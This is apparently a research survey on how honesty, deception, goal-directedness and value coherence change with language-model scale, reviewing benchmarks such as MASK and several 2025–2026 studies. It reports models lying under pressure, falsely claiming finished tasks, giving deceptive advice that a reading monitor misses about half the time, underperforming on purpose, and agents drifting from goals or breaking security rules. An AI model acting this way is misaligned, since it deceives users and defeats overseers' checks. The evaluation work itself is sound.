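Evasions can also hide differences between large models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly equal official scores, 73.4% and 72.0%, but Claude answered honestly in 47.6% of cases and Llama in 21.6%. A developer could raise the official score just by training a model to change the subject.

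When Ren and colleagues dropped the examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between honesty and compute became weaker. It vanished when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted the prompt as a failure if any run contained a lie. Small models lie occasionally on many prompts, so the ten-run rule affected the smallest Qwen2.5 model more than the largest. The smallest model's failure rate rose from 15.4% to 41.1%, while the largest model's rose from 49.2% to 61.9%. In a reply to a reader, Ren and colleagues said they kept the "no belief" examples in the main score because dropping different examples for each model might make the comparison unfair.

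### Are larger models' beliefs more stable?

Larger models pass MASK's consistency checks more often, so MASK identifies more beliefs that they could contradict, but each belief isn't necessarily harder to dislodge. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activity to estimate how strongly a model supports a statement, first alone and then given another statement that the model doesn't reject. A belief's stability is the share of those other statements that leave support for it above a threshold. For example, support for "Oslo is in Norway" may be fragile in a model that also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

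Dies and colleagues found no consistent relation between stability and size across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. This is compatible with the MASK result because giving the same answer several times is an easier test, and because most of the fall in "neither" in Qwen2.5 happens below 3 billion parameters, outside the range they studied.

If a model's belief is unstable, pressure might change the belief instead of making the model lie. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs with similar support and found that the less stable ones usually shifted more when a user kept disagreeing, though many of the individual differences were uncertain. To avoid changing the model's beliefs, MASK's prompts don't claim new evidence. Analysts can also check whether a belief changed by asking the model again once the pressure is gone, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but they would have to repeat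 this at every model size.

### Newer models and role-play

Some newer models lie far less on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's safety reports, gives honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The LessWrong forum post *smarter models lie less* reports 95% for an earlier model, Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning, and argues that honesty now improves with capability. The post also lists reasons for doubt, including that the correlation is modest.

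In the blog post on repeating the benchmark, most of the seven newer models followed the old trend toward more lying or fell below it. The other two were much more honest than expected from their estimated compute and were also among the most accurate. This suggests that what a developer trains for can matter more than size.

The latest result also raises doubts about what MASK measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model scored lower on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When system prompts called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning described the claims as false but "low-harm". In Anthropic's broader audit of simulated conversations, the model was somewhat more honest than its predecessors and made fewer false claims to have finished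 a task.

Both results can be correct, because following an instruction to write something false differs from deceiving a user unprompted. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction, but they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check whether each response showed it. A model that treats the pressure prompt as a role to play may not be trying to make anyone believe the claim.

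The measured lie rate could rise with model size because larger models follow instructions more reliably. Suppose a small model follows 50% of system prompts and a large one 90%, except that each refuses half of the instructions to lie that it would otherwise follow. The lie rate rises from 25% to 45%, even though the models are equally willing to lie. An analyst could measure compliance with equally complicated but harmless instructions, and compare requests for labeled fiction with requests where a reader would rely on the false claim.

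### Deception without an obvious motive

A test without pressure gives the opposite trend. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* uses puzzles made of facts such as "Anna can contact Ben". The model must say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last, and in some puzzles one link is missing. A shorter follow-up question covers only the part of the chain around the missing link. If the model answers the long question wrong but the short one right, the contradiction adds to its score for deceptive behavior. A second score, for deceptive intention, compares success on complete and broken chains to see whether the model tends to invent links or to deny them. Reversed versions of the questions cancel out any habit of answering "yes" or "no".

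Both scores fall with model size, with correlations of about -0.6 (R² is 0.34 for behavior and 0.36 for intention). The study lists only eight open models with known sizes, and a correlation of that strength could easily arise by chance in a sample that small (p above 0.1).

Larger models could also score better here because they are better at puzzles. Suppose a small model gets 30% of the long questions wrong and 95% of the short ones right. If the errors are independent, it contradicts itself in 28.5% of cases. A larger model that gets 5% of the long questions wrong and 99% of the short ones right contradicts itself in about 5% of cases, even if it is no more honest. In the paper's results, stronger models began to contradict themselves at chains of 20 people and weaker ones at five. The paper acknowledges that the behavior score can't rule out a lack of ability, and treats high values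 on both scores as strong evidence of deception. But a model that assumed long chains were complete would also score high on both.

Both trends can be right, because lack of ability makes a small model look honest on MASK and deceptive on the puzzles. MASK gives models a motive to lie, and larger models have more beliefs to contradict and may follow the prompts better. The puzzles give no such motive, and larger models make fewer mistakes that look like deception.

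### The effect of reasoning first

Yuan and colleagues largely separated honesty from knowledge by stating the relevant facts in the question. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either correcting the manager or staying silent. The researchers measured the probability of each option immediately, and again after the model had reasoned for a set number of sentences.

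Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely in the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models tested, which had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but its length made little difference. If large models reason for longer by default than small ones, they may look more honest only because of the extra reasoning, so an analyst should hold reasoning length constant or fit a separate curve for each length.

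The reasoning text did not reliably reveal deceptive recommendations. Another model that read the text with the decision removed correctly predicted 97% of honest recommendations but only 53% of deceptive ones, about as good as guessing.

Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones when they reran or reworded the question. They take this as a sign that deception is a less stable state inside the model. But some of the difference would appear even without a difference in stability. If a model chose honesty at random in 80% of runs, a rerun would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones. The tests also cover only what models recommend, not what they do.

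### Skill that models don't use

An honest-looking result is weak evidence of honesty if the model doesn't know how to deceive. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tests for that knowledge with a game from economics. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver who wants to guess the number. The model's payoff is highest if the guess is too high by a known amount b. In the theory's most informative equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which range the number is in. With b = 0.12, there are two ranges, below and above 0.26.

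Instead, the models usually added b to the number, so with b = 0.12 a true value of 0.40 became 0.52. A receiver who has seen many such messages can subtract 0.12 and recover the true value. On a scale where 1 means that the messages reveal everything, the models averaged 0.82 at this b, while the equilibrium gives 0.18. Whether this was honest depends on the definition of honesty. The messages conveyed most of the information, but a model that presented 0.52 as the true number would be lying by MASK's standard.

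The models were then told how many ranges the equilibrium has. Four reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and b, while four models without reasoning almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore produce the strategy but didn't use it without this hint.

This is weak evidence of honesty, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, because the strategy would not have helped the sender. Against their receiver, which learned to interpret the messages, naming ranges at b = 0.12 has an expected penalty of about 0.050, compared with 0.014 for revealing the number. But testing whether a model can deceive when given a hint, and whether it does so without one, would work for other forms of deception, provided that deceiving helps the model.

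### Subtracting knowledge or designing it out

An analyst could try to remove knowledge from an existing truthfulness score with a formula. On yes-or-no questions, let k be the share of correct beliefs and h the probability that the model states its belief. If h is the same for correct and incorrect beliefs, the share of true answers is

T = hk + (1 - h)(1 - k)

and solving for honesty gives

h = (T + k - 1)/(2k - 1)

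This estimate of h is imprecise for small models, because its denominator approaches zero when a model's beliefs are little better than guesses. With 1,000 questions, h = 0.8 and k known exactly, the standard error of h is 1.7 percentage points if 90% of the model's beliefs are correct and 16 points if 55% are.

Using regression to adjust for accuracy has a similar weakness. If accuracy and the logarithm of compute had a linear correlation of 0.87, the adjustment would roughly double the standard error of the effect of compute. It could also remove a real effect. If models lie more because they know more, holding knowledge constant hides part of the increase in lying that a developer wants to forecast.

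A safer approach is to design the test so that differences in knowledge don't affect the result. The test could use only propositions that every model in the family knows, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model had an accuracy of 20.8%, so at most about a fifth would remain. Putting the facts in the prompt lets the analyst keep the same examples at every model size. The analyst still has to confirm with a neutral question that each model can find and use the fact, and should fit the rates of honest answers, lies and evasions separately. At a lie rate near 50%, the 274 public MASK examples that put the facts in the prompt give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a rise like the one from 52% to 68% in Qwen2.5.

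## How can goal pursuit be measured separately from competence?

An honesty test can hold knowledge constant by putting the facts in the prompt, but a prompt can't supply skill. If a small model does worse than a large one, it may have less ability or may have used less of the ability it has, and the finished work may look the same either way.

Goal-directedness is how fully a model uses its capabilities toward a given goal. A weak model that does everything it can is more goal-directed than a strong one that stops at the first passable answer. The success rate on a task depends on both capability and goal-directedness, so it would rise with model size even if goal-directedness stayed constant. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) lists this confound among the basic problems of judging goals from behavior.

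### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve, after subtracting the result of random choices from both:

goal-directedness = (actual return - random return) / (return with full use of capabilities - random return)

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than chance, and 1 means that it makes full use of its capabilities. Suppose two models must each build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average.

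| Model | Could reach | Reaches | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 |
| B | 16.0 cm | 15.9 cm | 0.9/1.0 = 0.90 |

Model A builds the taller tower, but model B is more goal-directed.

The actual return is easy to observe. The return with full use of capabilities is not, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting each task into subtasks and testing the model on those separately. All four of their tasks take place in a text-based world of blocks:

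- In Information Gathering, the model builds the tallest possible two-block tower. Its height readings are noisy, but it can take as many as it likes.
- In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and divides all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. There are 3 ways to divide three blocks, 7 for four and 15 for five.
- In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the two towers, one action at a time.
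- The Combined Task adds the noisy measurements to all of this.

A simulation then puts the subtask results back together. For the Combined Task it works as follows.

1. Take the true heights of a set of blocks and add to each an error drawn from the model's results when its only job was to estimate a height.
2. Draw the number of arrangements that the model managed to list when its only job was to list them, and generate that many at random.
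3. Compute the height of the lower tower in each arrangement from the estimated heights, and add an error drawn from the model's results on that calculation.
4. Choose the arrangement that looks best, then change it by as much as the model typically went wrong when selecting an arrangement and when building one.
5. Record the true height of the lower tower. The average over many repetitions is the return with full use of capabilities.

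Information Gathering needs only the height errors, because the simulated model stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The researchers used three, four and five blocks, with 30 random seeds per setting.

### Models that measure once

The models included Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of them made full use of its capabilities in Information Gathering or the Combined Task. They took fewer readings per block when they needed the heights to build a tower than when they only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, then built a poor tower without measuring again.

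The score also diverged from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement in isolation, yet did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, which lowered their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but about as many as expected from their subtask results, so they scored very high.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model rather than the task. This consistency is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement across four independent tests would be. Three of the tasks reuse the same subtask results, so an error in those results would push a model's scores on all three in the same direction. All four tasks also involve stacking blocks.

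Long conversations can worsen a model's performance, which could be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness. To check for this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better on the subtasks than on the whole task, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in the Combined Task with four or more blocks.

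Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what it could have built.

### Persistence and extra measurements

Two other measures from the same study need no simulation. The first is persistence after a setback. A tower falls during the task, and the researchers record the average height the model achieves, which is greater if the model rebuilds than if it gives up. The second is the number of readings a model takes before it submits a height. The models rank in much the same order on both measures as on the main score, except for the Gemini models on the first and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the second.

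Such counts are easy enough to collect at every model size, but they don't correct for capability. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept measuring, so the researchers reported medians. The means showed a much weaker trend across models.

Extra readings also eventually stop being useful. Suppose one block is 10 cm tall, another is 9 cm, and each reading has a standard deviation of 1 cm. A model that took one reading of each block would pick the shorter one 24% of the time. With four readings of each, the error rate would fall to 8%, and with sixteen, to 0.2%. If the blocks differed by 3 cm, a single reading of each would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time. A model that took sixteen would then be wasting effort, but it would look more goal-directed if we measured goal pursuit by counting readings.

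Newer agents do waste effort in this way. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort settings led agents to verify their work more but did not reliably improve the outcome. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the official check. A run at low effort passed.

### What if a model coasts on the subtasks too?

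The method depends on the subtasks revealing a model's full ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask requires less goal-directedness than a long task. If model A above were equally careless in both, the simulation would predict a tower of 16.2 cm instead of 16.8, and model A's score would be a perfect 1. A model that deliberately underperformed everywhere would also score 1. The score therefore measures how much effort drops between short subtasks and long tasks, which is only part of what most people mean by pursuing a goal.

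The opposite error arises if the subtasks leave out a skill. A model might be good at measuring and stacking but fail to work out that it should measure before it stacks. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models almost always identified the right approach. But in three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one. The hint supplied part of the skill of combining the steps, and a small model may need more such help than a large one.

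Bad luck can also accumulate in a long task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that each step an agent takes off the usual path to a solution makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it as well. If so, an agent could fail a long task through a few random slips despite doing well on each part. (Whether variation between samples should itself count as a failure to pursue the goal is a separate issue.)

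### Fitting a curve to a ratio

The ratio becomes unstable when a model can do little better than chance. Suppose the actual return and the return with full capabilities each have an independent standard error of 0.2 cm. Model A's score of 0.67 then has a standard error of about 0.13. A smaller model that could beat random choice by at most 0.3 cm, and actually beat it by 0.2 cm, would also score 0.67, but with a standard error of 0.8. Testing both returns on the same blocks cancels some of this error. Everitt and colleagues dropped models that failed to understand a task, which is reasonable for comparing models but could remove the least capable models from a scaling curve.

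*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, and concludes that the top scores are too close to the ceiling for the test to show whether future models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. An analyst could instead plot each score's distance from 1, as scaling laws do with avoidable loss. But for a score of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.03, that distance runs from 0.02 to 0.08 within one standard error, a fourfold range. Harder tasks would help more, but according to the post, the method only works if a task splits cleanly into parts and performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole.

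Dividing by capability also changes the slope of the score against model size. For example, if three models of increasing size can reach 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6 cm above random, but each always stops 0.6 cm short of its best, their scores are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.83. One analyst could report that goal-directedness rises with size and another that the shortfall is constant, so a study should publish the actual and best returns along with their ratio.

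Apparently no one has repeated the block tests on models from 2026 or on several sizes of one model family. Everitt and colleagues saw no strong relation between capability and goal-directedness, but they tested only a few models, which differed in many ways besides size.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a size series. Gemma 2 models were given ten buttons with unknown average payouts and 50 turns to earn as much as possible. A good strategy is to try every button before settling on one. When the models could reason first, the 2-billion-parameter version tried 40% of the buttons, and the 9- and 27-billion versions both tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, while the largest mostly did not.

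Schmied and colleagues also compared models' written reasoning with their choices. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the choices that followed correct reasoning were greedy, meaning the model took the best button it had tried so far. The 64% figure is close to a capability-normalized measure because it counts only cases where the model had worked out what to do. Measuring it at several model sizes could give a curve without simulating full effort.

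*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests five more sizes, using Qwen3 agents of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that check and move files. Violations fell gradually with size in agents without reasoning, but fell sharply between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in agents with reasoning. The smallest model made so few attempts that its rates are imprecise. The study doesn't divide violations by what each model could have done, so the sharp drop may well reflect greater capability.

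### Inferring the goal from behavior

The ratio requires someone to name the goal and reward in advance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from behavior instead. They count a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues a goal helps predict what it does, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

In their example, a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and no cheese -1. Among all the ways of behaving that earn a given average payoff, the method uses the most random one, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. This gives

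P(toward the cheese) = 1/(1 + e^(-2β))

where β is how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at very large β it never misses. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives exactly 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = -0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = -0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the maximum-entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value for one two-way decision, and the maximum grows with the number of decisions.

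This measure addresses a different question from Everitt and colleagues'. Two kinds of mouse illustrate the difference: one has a perfect nose but gets distracted, while the other always follows its nose, which is right only 80% of the time.

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | Could get it | Maximum-entropy score | Capability-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, perfect nose | 80% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
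| Attentive, poor nose | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 1.00 |

A maximum-entropy score computed from the true position of the cheese doesn't separate goal pursuit from competence. A curve fitted to it would rise as models became more competent, which is the confusion the ratio is meant to avoid. The score also ignores direction, so a mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would get 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign in such cases would fix this.

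This method's advantage is that it can search for goals nobody specified, by trying many possible reward functions and keeping the one that predicts behavior best. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with an agent on a small grid with a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, the score for the specified goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a reward for reaching only those squares predicted its behavior well.

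This method is difficult to apply to a language model. Any system that always gives the same response in the same situation is maximally goal-directed toward its own outputs, so the analyst has to measure goal-directedness toward something outside the text, such as the state of a company's files. The method also requires running other strategies in the same environment, and the computation may be infeasible when the environment is large.

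Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior in one maze fits all three. They accept that correcting for capability could help with some odd cases, such as a "cheese-craving" stone that cannot move. Despite their main objection, a scaling law can be fitted if every model gets the same stated goal, but the choice of goal would still affect the slope. If the goal were any tower above 14 cm instead of the tallest one, models A and B might both get full marks.

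Examining a model's internal activity may help separate goal pursuit from competence. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids and trained classifiers on its internal activity to decode its position, the goal's location and its planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded map, though the map was coarse. A wrong turn suggests a lack of ability if it fits an incorrect map, but a failure to act on the map if the map is correct and the turn contradicts it.

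Some grids also contained a useless key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The model solved nearly all of these grids, so inability is unlikely to explain this behavior. The same test would be easy to run on a family of models, as long as the grids were simple enough for the smallest model to solve.

### Goals that drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent is told to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pressure it to act against that goal. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal without pressure and 60% with pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Comparing a model's behavior with and without pressure removes some of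 the effect of competence. But a weak model that invests only 20% correctly without pressure can't score above 0.2, even if it abandons the goal completely.

More capable models did not consistently drift less. With a simple instruction to maximize profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with drift scores above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended between 0.5 and 0.6. In another setting, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of this setting, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. A curve fitted to either setting alone would be misleading about the other. Agents also failed to sell unsuitable stocks more often than they bought them, so the trend could depend on which failure an analyst counts.

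*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps, so the original test can no longer distinguish between them. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings.

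The instructions caused part of this apparent drift. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only after the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Other models named the right goal but still failed to sell their old stocks, possibly because they lacked competence. When the researchers changed the goal halfway through a further test, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old one. They would score high on a measure of persistence but very low on a measure of following the current instruction.

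### Whose goal is it?

All of these language model tests state the goal in the prompt. But developers also train models to be harmless, brief and quick, and a model that takes one reading per block may be serving those goals well. A low score on the stated goal could therefore reflect strong pursuit of another goal.

There is little evidence about the goals that models bring to a task themselves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a gap between what a range of recent models preferred and what they worked toward, though it did not test the most advanced ones. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals in a learning game. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most models either kept using one solution they had found or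 did surprisingly badly.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) compared a prompted goal with a model's own leanings. They gave coding agents a rule that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and added code comments with arguments for breaking it. Then they reversed the rule and the comments. GPT-5 mini broke the rule favoring efficiency more and more often, reaching 100% of runs by the ninth of twelve tasks, but rarely broke the rule favoring security. If incompetence alone caused the violations, and the two rules were equally hard to follow, the model would break both at similar rates.

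The same design could work across model sizes. Suppose a small model breaks the efficiency rule 50% of the time and the security rule 30% of the time, and a large one breaks them 30% and 15.5% of the time. The difference between the two rules is 0.85 in log-odds for both models. If greater skill lowers the log-odds of breaking either rule by the same amount, the preference for security is the same in both models, even though the lower rates make the large model seem more committed to whatever goal it receives.

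## Do models become more consistent as they grow?

A goal-directedness score averages over many runs, so it can't show whether a model falls short in the same way each time. This matters because an error that recurs in every run is easier to find in testing, but more dangerous if it serves a bad goal. Two well-known studies seem to conflict on how consistency changes with size. One found that larger models' preferences are more consistent with one another. The other found that on the hardest questions, larger models' errors are no more repeatable than smaller models' errors, and sometimes less.

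### Fitting a utility to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order and combined the answers into one probability per pair.

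They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favors it. Their Thurstonian model treats an outcome's utility as a new draw from a bell curve at every choice, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. If outcome x has mean μ_x and variance σ_x^2, then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x - μ_y)/sqrt(σ_x^2 + σ_y^2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model picks x in 84% of choices.

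Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test. The researchers started with a random set of pairs and fitted the means and variances. They then added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted again. To test the result, they checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in pairs they had left out.

These predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues plotted the cycles against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so strictly the trend is with capability rather than size.

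Cycles can become less common without any change in how a model ranks outcomes. The table shows three outcomes in a fixed order. Each outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5, and the gaps between neighboring mean utilities are equal. Only the size of those gaps changes.

| Gap between neighbors | Picks the better of two neighbors | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 15.6% |
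| 1 | 84% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.05% |

A model with stronger preferences therefore has fewer cycles, even if its ranking is no more orderly. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models choose more decisively, so some of the fall in cycles may be the same finding measured another way.

### Order effects

Some models answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Offered a car or money, GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference. It also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting pairs left out of the fit.

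A habit of favoring "A" would produce the same pattern. If the habit adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, it determines the answer when the options are nearly equal but not when they are far apart. Averaging over both orders keeps the habit from favoring either option, but it also makes real preferences look weaker. For a model whose log-odds are 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z and 2 for x over z, the chance of a cycle is 12.7% without the habit and 20.9% when calculated from the averaged preferences with it. If larger models merely lost the habit, their values would appear to become more coherent.

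In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were Quora questions, cycles became rarer as general capability rose (a correlation of -0.67). Leaving out the six models with a strong preference for one position weakened the correlation to -0.60, and the rank correlation, at -0.43, was no longer significant. With professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only -0.25, which was also not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all models included because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing a model's choices, but a developer who wants to forecast values needs to know which cause of cycles is becoming weaker.

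Recent models also leave little room for consistency to rise with size, because the small ones already score high. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the utility fit on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%, and the much more capable Qwen3.6-Plus scored only 95.6%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured transitivity on an index with a maximum of 1 and found 0.957 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B.

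### A harder test of coherence

A utility can fit a fixed list of outcomes well and still fail when the outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If a model has coherent preferences, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement.

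On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves passed. The models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly, so they did recognize which version was better. Results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 did not rise steadily:

| Model | Curves that never fall, no reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
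| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge from scale and that reasoning helps more than size does. They add that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

However, a flat curve passes this test automatically. A model that always answered "A" would win exactly half of the comparisons at every step and score 100%. This seems to affect the real results. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a significant upward trend. A version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, but 87.4% of its curves showed a significant trend. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit may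 come from flatter curves. The test is good evidence that a high utility fit can hide local reversals, but its pass rate is a poor candidate for a scaling law.

### What a forced choice leaves out

*Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries using two rating scales. The model favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had one.

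This undermines the claim that the model has a strong ranking of nationalities, but not the finding that cycles become rarer. Khan and colleagues tested one model on one topic, and they averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates. Their result does show that consistency and strength are different things. A model could lean very slightly toward one country in each pair, in an order without a single cycle, and still choose "no preference" whenever it can. (Neutral answers can also mislead, as they did in the comparison of stated and enacted values.)

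The two studies also report different results on how stable the answers are. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted survey answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between utilities fitted in seven languages and under different phrasings, labels and spellings, though they report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both results can be right, because a correlation doesn't change when all outcomes shift equally, and none of Mazeika and colleagues' variations offered a neutral option.

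### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian model assumes that a language model has one ranking and applies it with some noise. The language model may instead have several rankings and use different ones in different runs. If it follows the orders x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y equally often, it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each in two thirds of runs. The combined preferences form a cycle, even though the preferences within each run are consistent.

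In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly picked the old woman over the athlete. Every model had more of these inconsistencies than a single ranking with equal noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

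That test doesn't strictly rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows the noise to differ between outcomes. But no version of that model can produce a cycle in the majority choices, like the one with the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did.

The effective number of rankings shows no simple trend. Between Gemma 3 12B and the newer Gemma 4 31B, it fell from 1.93 to 1.00 for the dilemmas but rose from 1.00 to 3.12 for jokes.

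### The share of error that varies between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied errors instead of preferences. They asked whether a model that fails does so consistently, as it would if it pursued the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They ran each question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, summed over all questions, that comes from variance.

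With answers scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this is easy to work out. If the model gets a question wrong in a fraction q of runs, its squared error is q, its bias² is q², and its variance is q(1-q). Here are two models that are both wrong 10% of the time:

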